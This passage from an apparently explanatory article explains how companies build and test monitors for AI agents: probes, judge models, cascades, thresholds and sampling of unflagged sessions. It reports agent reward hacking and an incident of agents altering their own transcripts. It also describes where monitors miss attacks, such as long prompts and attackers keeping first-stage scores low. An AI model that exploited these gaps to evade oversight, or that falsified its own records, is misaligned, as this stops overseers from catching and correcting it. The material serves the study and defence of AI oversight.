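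The probe worked despite a substantial shift in the data, but the test was easier than real use. The team discarded ambiguous conversations and balanced the datasets so that half of the cases were high-stakes. GPT-4o also labelved both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for what counts as high-stakes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. At those rates, the probe in the running example would flag 1,042 sessions, of which 43 would be bad.

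Adding labelled examples from the intended setting helped a lot, and 32 were enough for a clear improvement, but 16 of those were high-stakes. If one session in 1,000 is bad, a company would have to review about 16,000 random sessions to find 16 bad ones, so it would probably have to stage bad sessions instead.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained stronger results with much more data. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, labelled by whether the assistant said something it had reason to believe was false. Most of the transcripts were simple, artificial conversations. The team then tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes"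 and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, slightly above the best language-model monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data.

These results show that probes trained on artificial lies can also detect sabotage by agents. They are weaker evidence of how well a fixed threshold would work, because the team set the thresholds for its recall figures on the test data. On the benchmark with longer episodes, the probes raised too many false alarms until the question was specifically about a hidden side task, and a company can't always name the misbehaviour in advance. The 1% false-positive rate was also per step, so the rate per session would be higher.

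Results with narrower training data were far worse. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful one. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two harmful datasets they had not been trained on.

Training a detector on many datasets does not ensure that it will work on new ones. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, trained probes on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. At a single threshold, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms on 0.4% of ordinary instructions from one source and 17.4% of emails from another. It caught 99% of the attacks in one dataset and 43% of the harmful requests in another. Eleven of the sources were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could label their prompts correctly in training just by recognising the source. That can't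 fully explain the errors, because accuracy also fell sharply on sources that contained both kinds of prompt. Seven standard methods for improving generalisation did not eliminate the drop in accuracy.

Hollinsworth and colleagues, by contrast, balanced their data exactly by label and controlled for length and number of messages. The studies are too different to prove that these precautions explain the difference in results, but that explanation agrees with what von Klinski and colleagues found. The safest training data includes good and bad examples from every source, with as few differences between them as possible besides the behaviour in question.

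Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether a detector's threshold still works on new data. They set jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran them on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Across four language models, a linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of the prompts in one collection and 15% to 26% in another. A higher threshold, set on real prompts, brought false alarms back to about 5% or below, but it also reduced average recall over twelve families of attack from 77–95% to 40–71%.

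The same experiments show how a detector can have a high AUROC but very low recall. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 11% of the attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. With a lower threshold that flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, it caught all the attacks. Nearly all the attacks scored higher than about nine in ten harmless prompts, which is enough for a high AUROC, but most scored just below the higher threshold.

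Small fine-tuned judges have the same problem. In one test, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, trained on about 1,800 examples of secure and insecure code, scored answers to everyday safety questions. The answers came from two copies of a larger model, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on secure code. The small judge gave the insecure copy's answers higher scores on average. The difference was small but statistically significant, and Anthropic's much larger Sonnet 4.5 did not detect it. On new coding tasks, however, the small judge missed a dangerous command that runs text as code. Sonnet caught the command, which appeared in none of the small judge's training examples.

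### Longer contexts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made up mostly of harmless code. The probe that averages over the whole text missed 13.7% of the attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long prompts, where a harmful request of a few dozen tokens hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands.

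Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this but causes more false alarms on long prompts, because more text gives more chances for a high score. One such design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of harmless short ones. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by accident, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to cause one.

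The team's selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones, and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. These figures are good evidence of how the probe performs at a fixed threshold, because the team set the thresholds on separate data. However, the team compared designs on the test data before choosing this one.

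The new design did not handle other shifts in the data as well. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a written prompt, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones. A probe that has passed a test on long inputs may therefore still need to be combined with a judge model to catch disguised attacks.

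### A new monitored model

A probe's weights apply to the activations of one model. If the company replaces its agent's model, the same position in the list of activations may represent something else, even when the sessions look identical to a reader. The builder then has to retrain the probe and repeat every test.

Retraining a probe for a different model on the same examples doesn't guarantee the same performance. In Fomin's experiments on a dataset of malicious instructions planted in tool results, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every type of probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family. On the large model Kimi K3, their simple linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, and probes that combined information across layers and tokens reached 0.98.

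A probe can also be kept on a model that doesn't change. *AgentDecept* (2026) feeds transcripts of an agent built on Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applies the probe to the second model's activations. This works even if the agent's own activations are unavailable, but it misses any sign of deception that appears only in them. The probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The false alarms are counted per turn and the detections per transcript, so dividing one rate by the other would not give a valid likelihood ratio.

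### A test procedure

The builder should first set aside whole sources. A source is anything a group of cases has in common, such as a dataset, a client, a team of testers or a model that generated the examples. Fomin's comparison shows why a random split is not enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when leaving out one source at a time. Across four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The billing company could leave out all sessions from one client and all staged attacks from one team, then repeat the test with a different client and team.

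When a builder divides data into parts, or folds, for training and testing, related cases must also stay in the same fold. Steps from one session are related, as are rewrites of one attack and repeated runs of one task. If related cases are split between the training and test data, the detector can succeed by recognising near-copies. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured this kind of overlap for detectors of planted instructions. Shared templates are easy to overlook. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject and tested it on lies about other subjects, but the same role-play template introduced every lie. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

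The builder should next set the threshold, before anyone looks at the test results. This requires enough cases that the detector should not flag, drawn from the traffic it will monitor. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that with 200 calibration prompts, a threshold meant for 5% false alarms could produce about 9% by chance. With the same number of prompts, a threshold meant for 1% would depend on the two highest scores.

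When bad sessions are rare, unlabeled ordinary traffic can be used for calibration, because nearly every flag is a false alarm. In the running example, the probe flags 5.1% of all sessions, close to its false-positive rate of 5%. A jump to 20% would reveal the shift at once. The fall in recall would not show up in the flag rate, so measuring it requires known bad sessions, real or staged.

The builder should then report recall and the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, separately for each source and type of misbehaviour, with the number of cases and the unit. A detector can catch most attacks and still miss one family entirely, which an overall average would not show. The builder can also include AUROC as a guide to whether a different threshold might help.

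The test data should also include harmless cases that resemble the target. Wang and colleagues used questions such as "How to kill a Python process" and found false-positive rates of 40% to 80%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of planted instructions. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect legitimate questions about past breaches and vulnerable code. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of these and 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. For the billing company, such cases would include sessions where the request authorised the agent to open the password file, and code with a legitimate exception for old invoices.

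Harmless test cases should also be produced in the same way as the bad ones. An earlier small judge, from the same work as the two-billion-parameter one, seemed to detect misbehaving models, but it flagged models fine-tuned on harmless data just as often, so it was only detecting fine-tuning. Similarly, if testers stage all of a company's bad sessions, they should stage some good ones as well.

This procedure measures how a detector performs under ordinary shifts in the data, not against an attacker who studies it and adapts. Fomin leaves that to separate tests, as do Tehabsim and colleagues.

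### When a case looks unfamiliar

A detector will still meet sessions unlike any in its tests, such as one ten times longer than the longest training example. The tool can abstain in these cases, which means reporting that it has no finding either way. The software must distinguish an abstention from a pass, where the tool checks a session and doesn't flag it. In the running example, a pass from the probe cuts the risk about ninefold from 0.1%, but an abstention should leave it unchanged. If the software treated abstentions as passes, anyone could get around the probe by making a session strange enough that the probe abstains.

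The tool could also report a wider range of uncertainty. If tests on held-out sources gave likelihood ratios between 3 and 18, an alarm on an unfamiliar session would mean a risk of between 0.3% and 1.8%, instead of just 1.8%. A formula with fixed weights would still give the alarm its old weight. The range covers only the shifts that someone has tested, so a new kind of session could fall outside it.

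The system can instead send the session to the judge or a person, with a note explaining why. This makes the best use of the judge's broader knowledge but requires spare capacity, because a new client could make thousands of sessions unfamiliar at once. McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues already send on the cases their probes can't decide, which are those with middling scores. But an unfamiliar session can have an extreme score, as when a short attack is averaged out over a very long prompt, so the system needs a separate check to find unfamiliar sessions.

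That check is another detector, with its own threshold and errors, and its builder usually has no examples of what it will need to catch. For example, MTK, the jailbreak detector in Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments, compares each prompt with stored examples and flags it if its pattern of activations departs from the harmless norm. Its threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but it flagged 12% to 27% of those from real users, whose writing differed from the curated examples.

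The detector also missed attacks that it could not distinguish from ordinary prompts. On Llama-3, with the threshold set on real prompts, it caught 97% of one set of harmful requests, but less than 1% of the same requests when they ended in an adversarial suffix, which is text added to defeat a model's safeguards. Adding similar attacks to the stored examples raised detection of that attack family on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%. On Mistral, the same change cut average recall on the other eleven families from 47% to between 10% and 14%.

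A probe can be right about a session even when the session is correctly flagged as unfamiliar. Fomin trained a classifier that identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy, so almost any new source is likely to look different from the old ones. Yet leaving a source out of training lowered the probe's accuracy, compared with a normal test split, by only 1 percentage point on one dataset and by 25 on another. A builder should therefore run the unfamiliarity check on held-out sources and compare the probe's error rates on flagged and unflagged sessions. If the rates are similar, the check only adds work.

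## Putting the tools and the judge in sequence

A builder who has separate error rates for a tool and a judge can use simple arithmetic to get a first estimate of how they will perform in a cascade. In the simplest cascade, a tool such as a probe scores every session, the judge reads only the sessions the probe flags, and people see only those the judge also flags.

### The running example as a cascade

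The judge receives the 5,085 sessions that the probe flags, of which 90 are bad. It catches 72 of the bad sessions (80%) and wrongly flags about 50 of the 4,995 good ones (1%). People then get about 122 flags, 59% of which are correct.

| | Judge alone | Probe, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the judge reads | 100,000 | 5,085 |
| Bad sessions caught | 80 | 72 |
| Bad sessions missed | 20 | 28 |
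| False alarms | 999 | 50 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 59% |
| Human review at ten minutes a flag | 180 hours | 20 hours |

The cascade misses eight more bad sessions than the judge alone, but it cuts both the judge's reading and the false alarms by about 95%. If the company has only 20 hours for review, the cascade is clearly better. Reviewers who picked 122 of the judge's 1,079 flags at random would find about 9 bad sessions, compared with 72 using the cascade.

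If the judge returns a score, the company could instead run it alone with a higher threshold. If its scores for good and bad sessions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that produces 50 false alarms would catch about 45 bad sessions. The cascade catches 72 with the same number of false alarms. The company could also lower the judge's threshold inside the cascade. If it accepted 999 false alarms, the same number as the judge produces alone, the judge could flag 20% of the good sessions it receives. It would then catch 99% of the bad ones it receives, or 89 in total. A cascade can therefore catch more bad sessions than its judge alone for the same number of false alarms, even though the probe is the weaker detector.

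The order of the two stages affects only the amount of computation, as long as the judge gives the same verdict whether or not its input includes the probe's flag. A session reaches people only if both the probe and the judge flag it, so the same sessions reach them in either order. Running the judge first would require 100,000 judge runs instead of 5,085.

### When the probe and the judge make the same mistakes

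These figures assume that the two components err independently. In practice, some harmless sessions look suspicious to both. A developer who asks an agent to replace old passwords, for example, will produce a session full of password files and unusual commands.

If the judge flags 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, about 500 false alarms reach human reviewers. Precision falls from 59% to 12.6%, and human review takes 95 hours instead of 20.

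The judge's overall false-positive rate could still be 1% if it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the good sessions that the probe doesn't flag. A test on ordinary traffic would not reveal the problem. The builder has to measure the judge on good sessions that the probe has flagged, since those are almost all the judge will see. In the worst case, all 999 of the judge's false alarms would be on sessions that the probe also wrongly flagged. Precision would then be about 6.7%, slightly lower than with the judge alone.

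Shared errors on bad sessions do less harm. If the 10 bad sessions that the probe misses are all among the 20 that the judge would miss, the cascade catches 80, the same as the judge alone. If the two sets don't overlap, it catches 70. The ideal first stage therefore misses the same bad sessions as the judge but raises false alarms on different good ones.

### The recall ceiling

The judge never receives the 10 bad sessions that the probe misses. Even with a perfect judge, the cascade's recall would be 90%, so improving the judge can catch at most 18 more bad sessions than the current 72. The company can raise this limit by lowering the probe's threshold, which sends more sessions to the judge. The table shows the effect, assuming that the probe's scores also follow bell curves of equal width and that the two components err independently.

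| Good sessions the probe flags | Recall ceiling | Sessions the judge reads | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 1,072 | 58 | 10 | 85% |
| 5% | 90% | 5,085 | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| 20% | 98% | 20,078 | 79 | 200 | 28% |
| All (no probe) | 100% | 100,000 | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |

If the probe's threshold is low enough to flag 20% of good sessions, the probe and judge together catch nearly as many bad sessions as the judge alone, with a fifth of the good sessions for the judge to read and a fifth of the false alarms. A first stage should therefore usually have a much lower threshold than a detector whose flags go straight to people. McKenzie and colleagues likewise consider their probes for high-stakes conversations too weak to use alone at a false-positive rate of 1%, but potentially effective as a first filter at 20% to 40%.

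The judge also misses some bad sessions, which lowers recall further. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, which can recover some of these misses. Sessions with probe scores above the upper threshold are flagged without going to the judge. Suppose the company sets that threshold so that only one good session in 10,000 exceeds it. Under the same bell curves, about 21 bad sessions and 10 good ones would skip the judge. The cascade would then catch 76 bad sessions instead of 72, with about 60 false alarms instead of 50. The company would need tens of thousands of good sessions to set this threshold reliably.

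### Sampling the sessions that nobody flagged

Later stages of a cascade review only the sessions the first stage flags, so the cascade produces no evidence about what the first stage misses. The usual remedy is to send a random sample of unflagged sessions to the judge or to human reviewers.

In the running example, the probe leaves 94,915 sessions unflagged, and 10 of them are bad. A 5% sample of the unflagged sessions contains 4,746, nearly as many as the probe flags, so it almost doubles the number of sessions the judge reads. The sample contains an average of 0.5 bad sessions, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

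The judge may overlook a bad session even when it is in the sample. At its usual recall of 80%, the judge finds none of the missed sessions about two-thirds of the time. It also raises about 47 false alarms, giving people over a third more flags to review.

Finding no bad sessions in the sample is therefore weak evidence about the probe's recall. Even if careful human reviewers found none in the 4,746, as many as 58 could remain among the unflagged sessions, at 95% confidence, and the probe's recall could be as low as 61%. A 5% sample is much better at detecting a complete failure. If the probe stopped flagging bad sessions, the sample would contain at least one of the 100 in more than 99% of cases. If recall fell only to 60%, as in the earlier example of a distribution shift, the sample would still have a 13% chance of containing no bad sessions.

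Combining samples over time makes them more likely to include a bad session that the probe missed. After six batches of 100,000 sessions, the probe will have missed about 60 bad ones, and the chance that the samples contain none of them falls to about 5%. Waiting for six batches may be too slow if one missed session can do serious damage.

The company can also sample more heavily just below the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, about 8 of the 10 missed sessions are among the roughly 15,000 sessions that score just below it. Taking all 4,746 sessions from this band would leave about a 5% chance of finding none of them. But a distribution shift can push a bad session's score far below the threshold, as when a probe averages a short attack over a very long prompt. So part of the sample should come from all unflagged sessions, and any estimate of total misses has to correct for the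 different sampling rates.

### Reusing the monitored model's computation

A cascade saves more when its first stage needs less computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a cheaper way to detect jailbreaks that request help with biological weapons. A separate classifier model has to process the whole prompt again. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

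Their detectors instead start from activations that the main model has already computed. One is a linear probe that scores each token and keeps a running average, giving equal weight to the new score and the previous average. The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches. One token with a score of 1 among tokens with scores of 0 raises the average to only 0.5, but three in a row raise it to 0.875, so a short harmful passage can stand out in a long prompt. Another detector is a copy of the model's final layer, retrained to classify the prompt as harmful or not. It shares the earlier layers with the main model, whose own behaviour doesn't change.

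The team trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on harmful prompts, including some disguised in unfamiliar ways and 2,500 attacks written by human testers. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that needs about 25% of the main model's computation. The running-average probe did about as well as a classifier that needs 2%. These results are for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters most for a deployed filter.

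For a cascade, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage,

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage sends on. They leave out harmful prompts because these are a negligible share of real traffic. With a second stage as large as the main model and *f* at 5%, the second stage adds 5% of the main model's computation. The choice of first stage then determines the rest:

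| First stage | Its own cost, % of main model | Total cost at *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Running-average probe | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | 7% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 9.25% |
| Large separate classifier | 25% | 30% |

The costs for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential.

In the experiments, cascades that started with the probe or the retrained layer used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the largest classifier on everything, with little loss of performance. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage. The probe was better when the compute budget was below 5% of what the largest model used, because the retrained layer would use most of that budget and leave little for the second stage.

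At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a first stage with a low threshold remove many more false alarms than true detections. The same effect appears in the running example, where the cascade caught 89 bad sessions and raised 999 false alarms.

An attacker could change this result by finding a way to keep the probe's score low, because the attack would then never reach the stronger model. The human testers who wrote the 2,500 attacks targeted other models and had no access to these detectors, so the experiments don't measure how easily an attacker could do this. A company whose users may be attackers should test the first stage separately, since an attack only has to get past that stage.

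### What decides the saving

Two later experiments with cascades found very different savings. McKenzie and colleagues matched the performance of a given judge with a half to a third of the compute. In one comparison, combining the probe with a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama model on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as running the Llama model alone on every case. Adding the probe also helped judges that were weaker than the probe. But no cascade did better than the strongest judge, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, when that judge was run on every case.

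McKenzie and colleagues' method of choosing cases for the judge would not work for rare misbehaviour. They ranked all conversations by probe score and sent on those closest to the middle of the ranking. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the middle was where the two groups met. In the running example, the middle of the ranking consists of ordinary good sessions. If the company sent the middle 10% to its judge, the judge would see almost none of the 100 bad sessions, 90 of which are in the top 5.1%. When misbehaviour is rare, the cases to send are those near or above the alarm threshold.

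Kramár and colleagues found a much larger saving. Their cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They measured error as a weighted average over nine test sets, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash alone scored 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%. The cascade had a lower error than either when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the result worse, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on prompts with extreme scores.

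The margins of error overlap for most of these settings, and Kramár and colleagues drew the cost curves from the test data, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The results are also a reason to compare several judges. Cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash did better at every cost than cascades with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger and more expensive. With the same prompt, Pro missed 16% of short attacks and Flash missed 8.6%.

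Much of the difference in savings could come from the share of bad cases, because a good first stage has to pass nearly all of them to the judge. If half of the company's sessions were bad, its probe would flag 47.5% of all sessions and cut the judge's reading by only about half.

Such high rates do occur. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of task attempts by three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. The paper seems to define reward hacking broadly, since its examples include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests. At a rate of 96%, the company's probe would send the judge 87% of all sessions. A developer monitoring a training run like this would do better to use the probe's scores to find the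 tasks that encourage cheating, then have a judge read a sample of sessions from each. Goodfire suggests using its probes to find broken environments and impossible tasks, and to pause runs while a hack is in progress.

The length of the flagged cases also affects how much computation the judge uses. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a linear probe with a running average flagged 1.0% of harmless short prompts and 13.6% of harmless long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A cascade with this probe would send the judge a disproportionate share of long prompts, which take the most computation to read. A builder should therefore calculate *f* as a share of tokens instead of cases.

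### When the judge cannot see what the probe detected

Goodfire's probes detected some reward hacks that monitors reading the models' chain of thought had missed. The probes use a direction in the model's activations that the team found with simple synthetic code examples. The text that most strongly activates it includes a passage about computers built to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Evidence from activations also doesn't depend on an accurate transcript. Goodfire recounts a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

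This advantage can disappear in a cascade. If the second stage is a judge that reads only the chain of thought, it will tend to dismiss the very cases that the probe was there to add. The system will then record them as false alarms of the probe, and a builder who tunes the probe on those records will make it less sensitive to them. (Whether the judge was right to dismiss an alarm needs a test of its own.)

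The company can avoid this by giving the second stage more evidence, such as the agent's actual file changes and the results of held-out tests. It can also send sessions with very high probe scores straight to a person, or have people review a sample of the sessions the judge dismissed. In the running example, the judge dismisses 4,963 of the 5,085 flagged sessions, and 18 of those dismissed are bad, or one in 276. Among the sessions the probe didn't flag, about one in 9,500 is bad. Reviewers therefore find far more misses per hour in dismissed sessions than in unflagged ones, although only the unflagged sessions contain the probe's own misses.

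### Adding more layers

Large AI companies have too much traffic for two stages to be enough. Goodfire mentions an investigation at Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts. At the rates in the running example, the probe would send about 24 million of these to the judge. The judge would flag about 587,000, which would take people nearly 98,000 hours to review.

The internal monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 has three more automated layers after its activation probes, including an investigative agent. It is meant to detect misalignment and unauthorised actions by agents early enough for people to intervene before an incident escalates.

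An investigative agent can be useful after a reviewer because it can gather evidence the reviewer didn't have. In the billing session, it could run the new code on invoices outside the test suite and see the rounding error come back. Suppose the billing company adds an agent that confirms 95% of the bad sessions it receives and clears 90% of the good ones. The agent would cut the cascade's 72 correct flags to 68 and its 50 false alarms to 5, for a precision of 93%. If the probe and judge shared errors and produced 500 false alarms, the agent would cut these to 50 and raise precision from 12.6% to 58%. Without new evidence, an agent rereading the same transcript would probably repeat many of the judge's mistakes.

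Each added layer also lowers the maximum share of bad sessions the system can catch. Four layers that each catch 90% of the bad sessions they receive would together catch 66%, if their misses are independent. Later layers therefore need very high recall, and uncertain cases should be passed on to the next layer. Each layer also adds delay, and the agent may keep working during the review. To stop an incident in progress, a system may have to pause the agent after an early layer's alarm and let the later layers decide whether it can resume.

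OpenAI evaluates its system with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat it. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only misbehaviour that someone noticed. If the monitors found most of it, the results will overstate recall. Simulated attacks can cover misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet, though they may be easier to recognise than the real thing. Of these methods, only audits of current traffic can find unnoticed misbehaviour in real use, but they have the same problem with rare events as the 5% sample.

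Such tests also have to start each case at the first layer. If the team hands recorded incidents directly to the reviewer, the test measures only the reviewer's recall. In the running example, that is 80%, but the whole cascade catches only 72%. The most useful report gives the number of cases left after each layer, because this shows which layer lost the others.

### Letting the general model go first

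All these cascades start with a narrow tool because a general model is expensive to run on every session. Most of that expense comes from rereading the session. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a way to avoid the rereading, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The model's intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so it has to process only the instruction and write a few tokens. The assessment records whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason.

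At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that it missed. Self-assessment could serve as a first stage, with the stronger classifier reading only the conversations that Claude flagged. If harmful conversations were rare, the classifier would then read a little over 1% of the traffic and still raise 78% of the flags it would have raised by reading everything.

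凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, puts the added computation at less than 2%. It reports that recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, and that recall for fraud stayed above 80% even when the team removed all fraud examples from the training data. If these figures are right, self-assessment generalizes beyond its training data better than narrow detectors tend to, but only when the monitored model is capable.

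At the running example's base rate, self-assessment would have nearly the same false-alarm problem as the judge alone. It would flag 78 bad sessions and 999 good ones, a precision of 7.2%. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic reduces the burden by grouping flags by organisation every night and sending accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. If errors were independent, a customer with 1,000 harmless conversations would receive about 10 flags, and one with 1,000 harmful conversations would receive about 780. Grouping helps less when errors are correlated, as with a security company whose legitimate work always looks like an attack.

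The article also reports that self-assessment did poorly as a live filter. When the system used it to block conversations immediately, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could learn from each block what to change. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers get no such feedback. The same concern applies to any cascade that blocks users based on its first stage.

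Self-assessment suits misuse, where the suspect is the user, but it is much less suitable when the suspect is the agent. In the billing session, it would rely on the agent that disguised the branch to report the disguise. The agent might do so, but this wouldn't be trusted monitoring, because the reviewer is the untrusted model itself.

For misuse, a company can use both kinds of first stage. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. Suppose a judge reads every session that either the probe or self-assessment flags, at the rates given above. If the two err independently, the recall ceiling rises from 90% to 98%, and the judge reads about 6,000 sessions. Lowering the probe's threshold to reach the same ceiling would mean reading about 20,000. The real gain is likely to be smaller because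 both detectors depend on how the same model processes the conversation, so a prompt that misleads the model may get past both.

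## Combining scores with learned weights

In a cascade, the probe's score only determines whether the judge reads a session. Score fusion instead adds the probe's and judge's scores, with a weight for each. A builder who knows the error rates can calculate the weights using probability theory. Otherwise, a program has to learn them from labelled sessions.

### From likelihood ratios to weights

By Bayes' theorem, each signal multiplies the odds that a session is bad by its likelihood ratio. If two components err independently, both ratios apply:

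odds after both signals = prior odds × probe's ratio × judge's ratio

In the running example, a probe alarm multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 18, and a judge alarm multiplies them by 80. If the prior odds are 1 to 999, both alarms together raise them to 1,440 to 999, or a 59% chance that the session is bad.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum. With natural logarithms, the prior odds become −6.91, the probe's alarm adds 2.89 and the judge's alarm adds 4.38, for a total of 0.37. The amount each alarm adds is its weight. The judge's alarm has the larger weight, even though the probe catches more bad sessions, because the judge raises far fewer false alarms. Silence also has a weight, −2.25 for the probe and −1.60 for the judge. A tool that abstains has a ratio of 1 and therefore a weight of 0.

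| Probe | Judge | Combined ratio | Bad sessions | Good sessions | Chance that a session is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 1,440 | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Silent | Alarm | 8.4 | 8 | 949 | 0.8% |
| Alarm | Silent | 3.6 | 18 | 4,945 | 0.4% |
| Silent | Silent | 0.02 | 2 | 93,956 | 0.002% |

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent among good sessions and also among bad ones. With the shared false alarms described for the cascade, the judge's ratio among probe alarms falls from 80 to 8, which lowers the probability from 59% to 12.6%. In the extreme case where someone entered the judge's verdict twice, the formula would multiply 80 by 80 and give 86%, but the second copy adds no evidence, so the true figure is still 7.4%.

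### Why ranking by likelihood ratio is best

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result that tells a builder which sessions to flag first. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, among all rules with a given false-positive rate, the highest recall comes from flagging the cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold. (If many cases are exactly at the threshold, the rule may have to flag a random part of them.)

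Flagging sessions in order of their likelihood ratios catches the most bad sessions for a given number of false alarms, because the ratio measures how much recall the company gets for each unit of false positives. Suppose a rule flags some sessions with a ratio of 3.6 and leaves out others with a ratio of 8.4. Replacing the first group with enough of the second to keep the number of false alarms the same more than doubles the number of bad sessions found in that part of the list. A swap like this can improve any rule that doesn't follow the order of the ratios.

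In the table, a company that can handle 50 false alarms should flag only the sessions with two alarms, which will catch 72 bad ones. If it can handle 999, it should also flag the sessions where only the judge raised an alarm, for a total of 80. Adding the sessions where only the probe raised an alarm brings the total to 98, with 5,944 false alarms. The prior odds do not affect this order because they multiply every ratio by the same number. However, the lemma requires the true ratios, and it does not determine how many false alarms to accept. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua, Baskerville and colleagues, 2025) uses the lemma to allocate interventions under a budget that also covers the monitors, and reports more than double the recall of a naive baseline in a code review setting.

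The table uses only whether each component raised an alarm, so a score just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. Suppose both components' scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the estimates for cascades, and their errors are independent. With 999 false alarms, the best weighted sum of the two scores catches 98 bad sessions, compared with 80 for the judge alone and 89 for the cascade. With 50 false alarms, it catches 85, compared with 72 for the cascade. However, the weighted sum requires the judge to read all 100,000 sessions.

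### Learning the weights from labelled sessions

Logistic regression is the standard way to learn the weights. Builders train it in the same way as a linear probe, but on the components' outputs instead of a model's activations. The raw score is

s = b + w₁ × probe output + w₂ × judge output.

The sigmoid function again turns s into a probability. If each component outputs 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence, and their errors are independent, the learned weights will be about 5.14 for the probe and 5.98 for the judge, given enough data. Each weight is the difference between that component's alarm and silence weights in the Bayesian sum.

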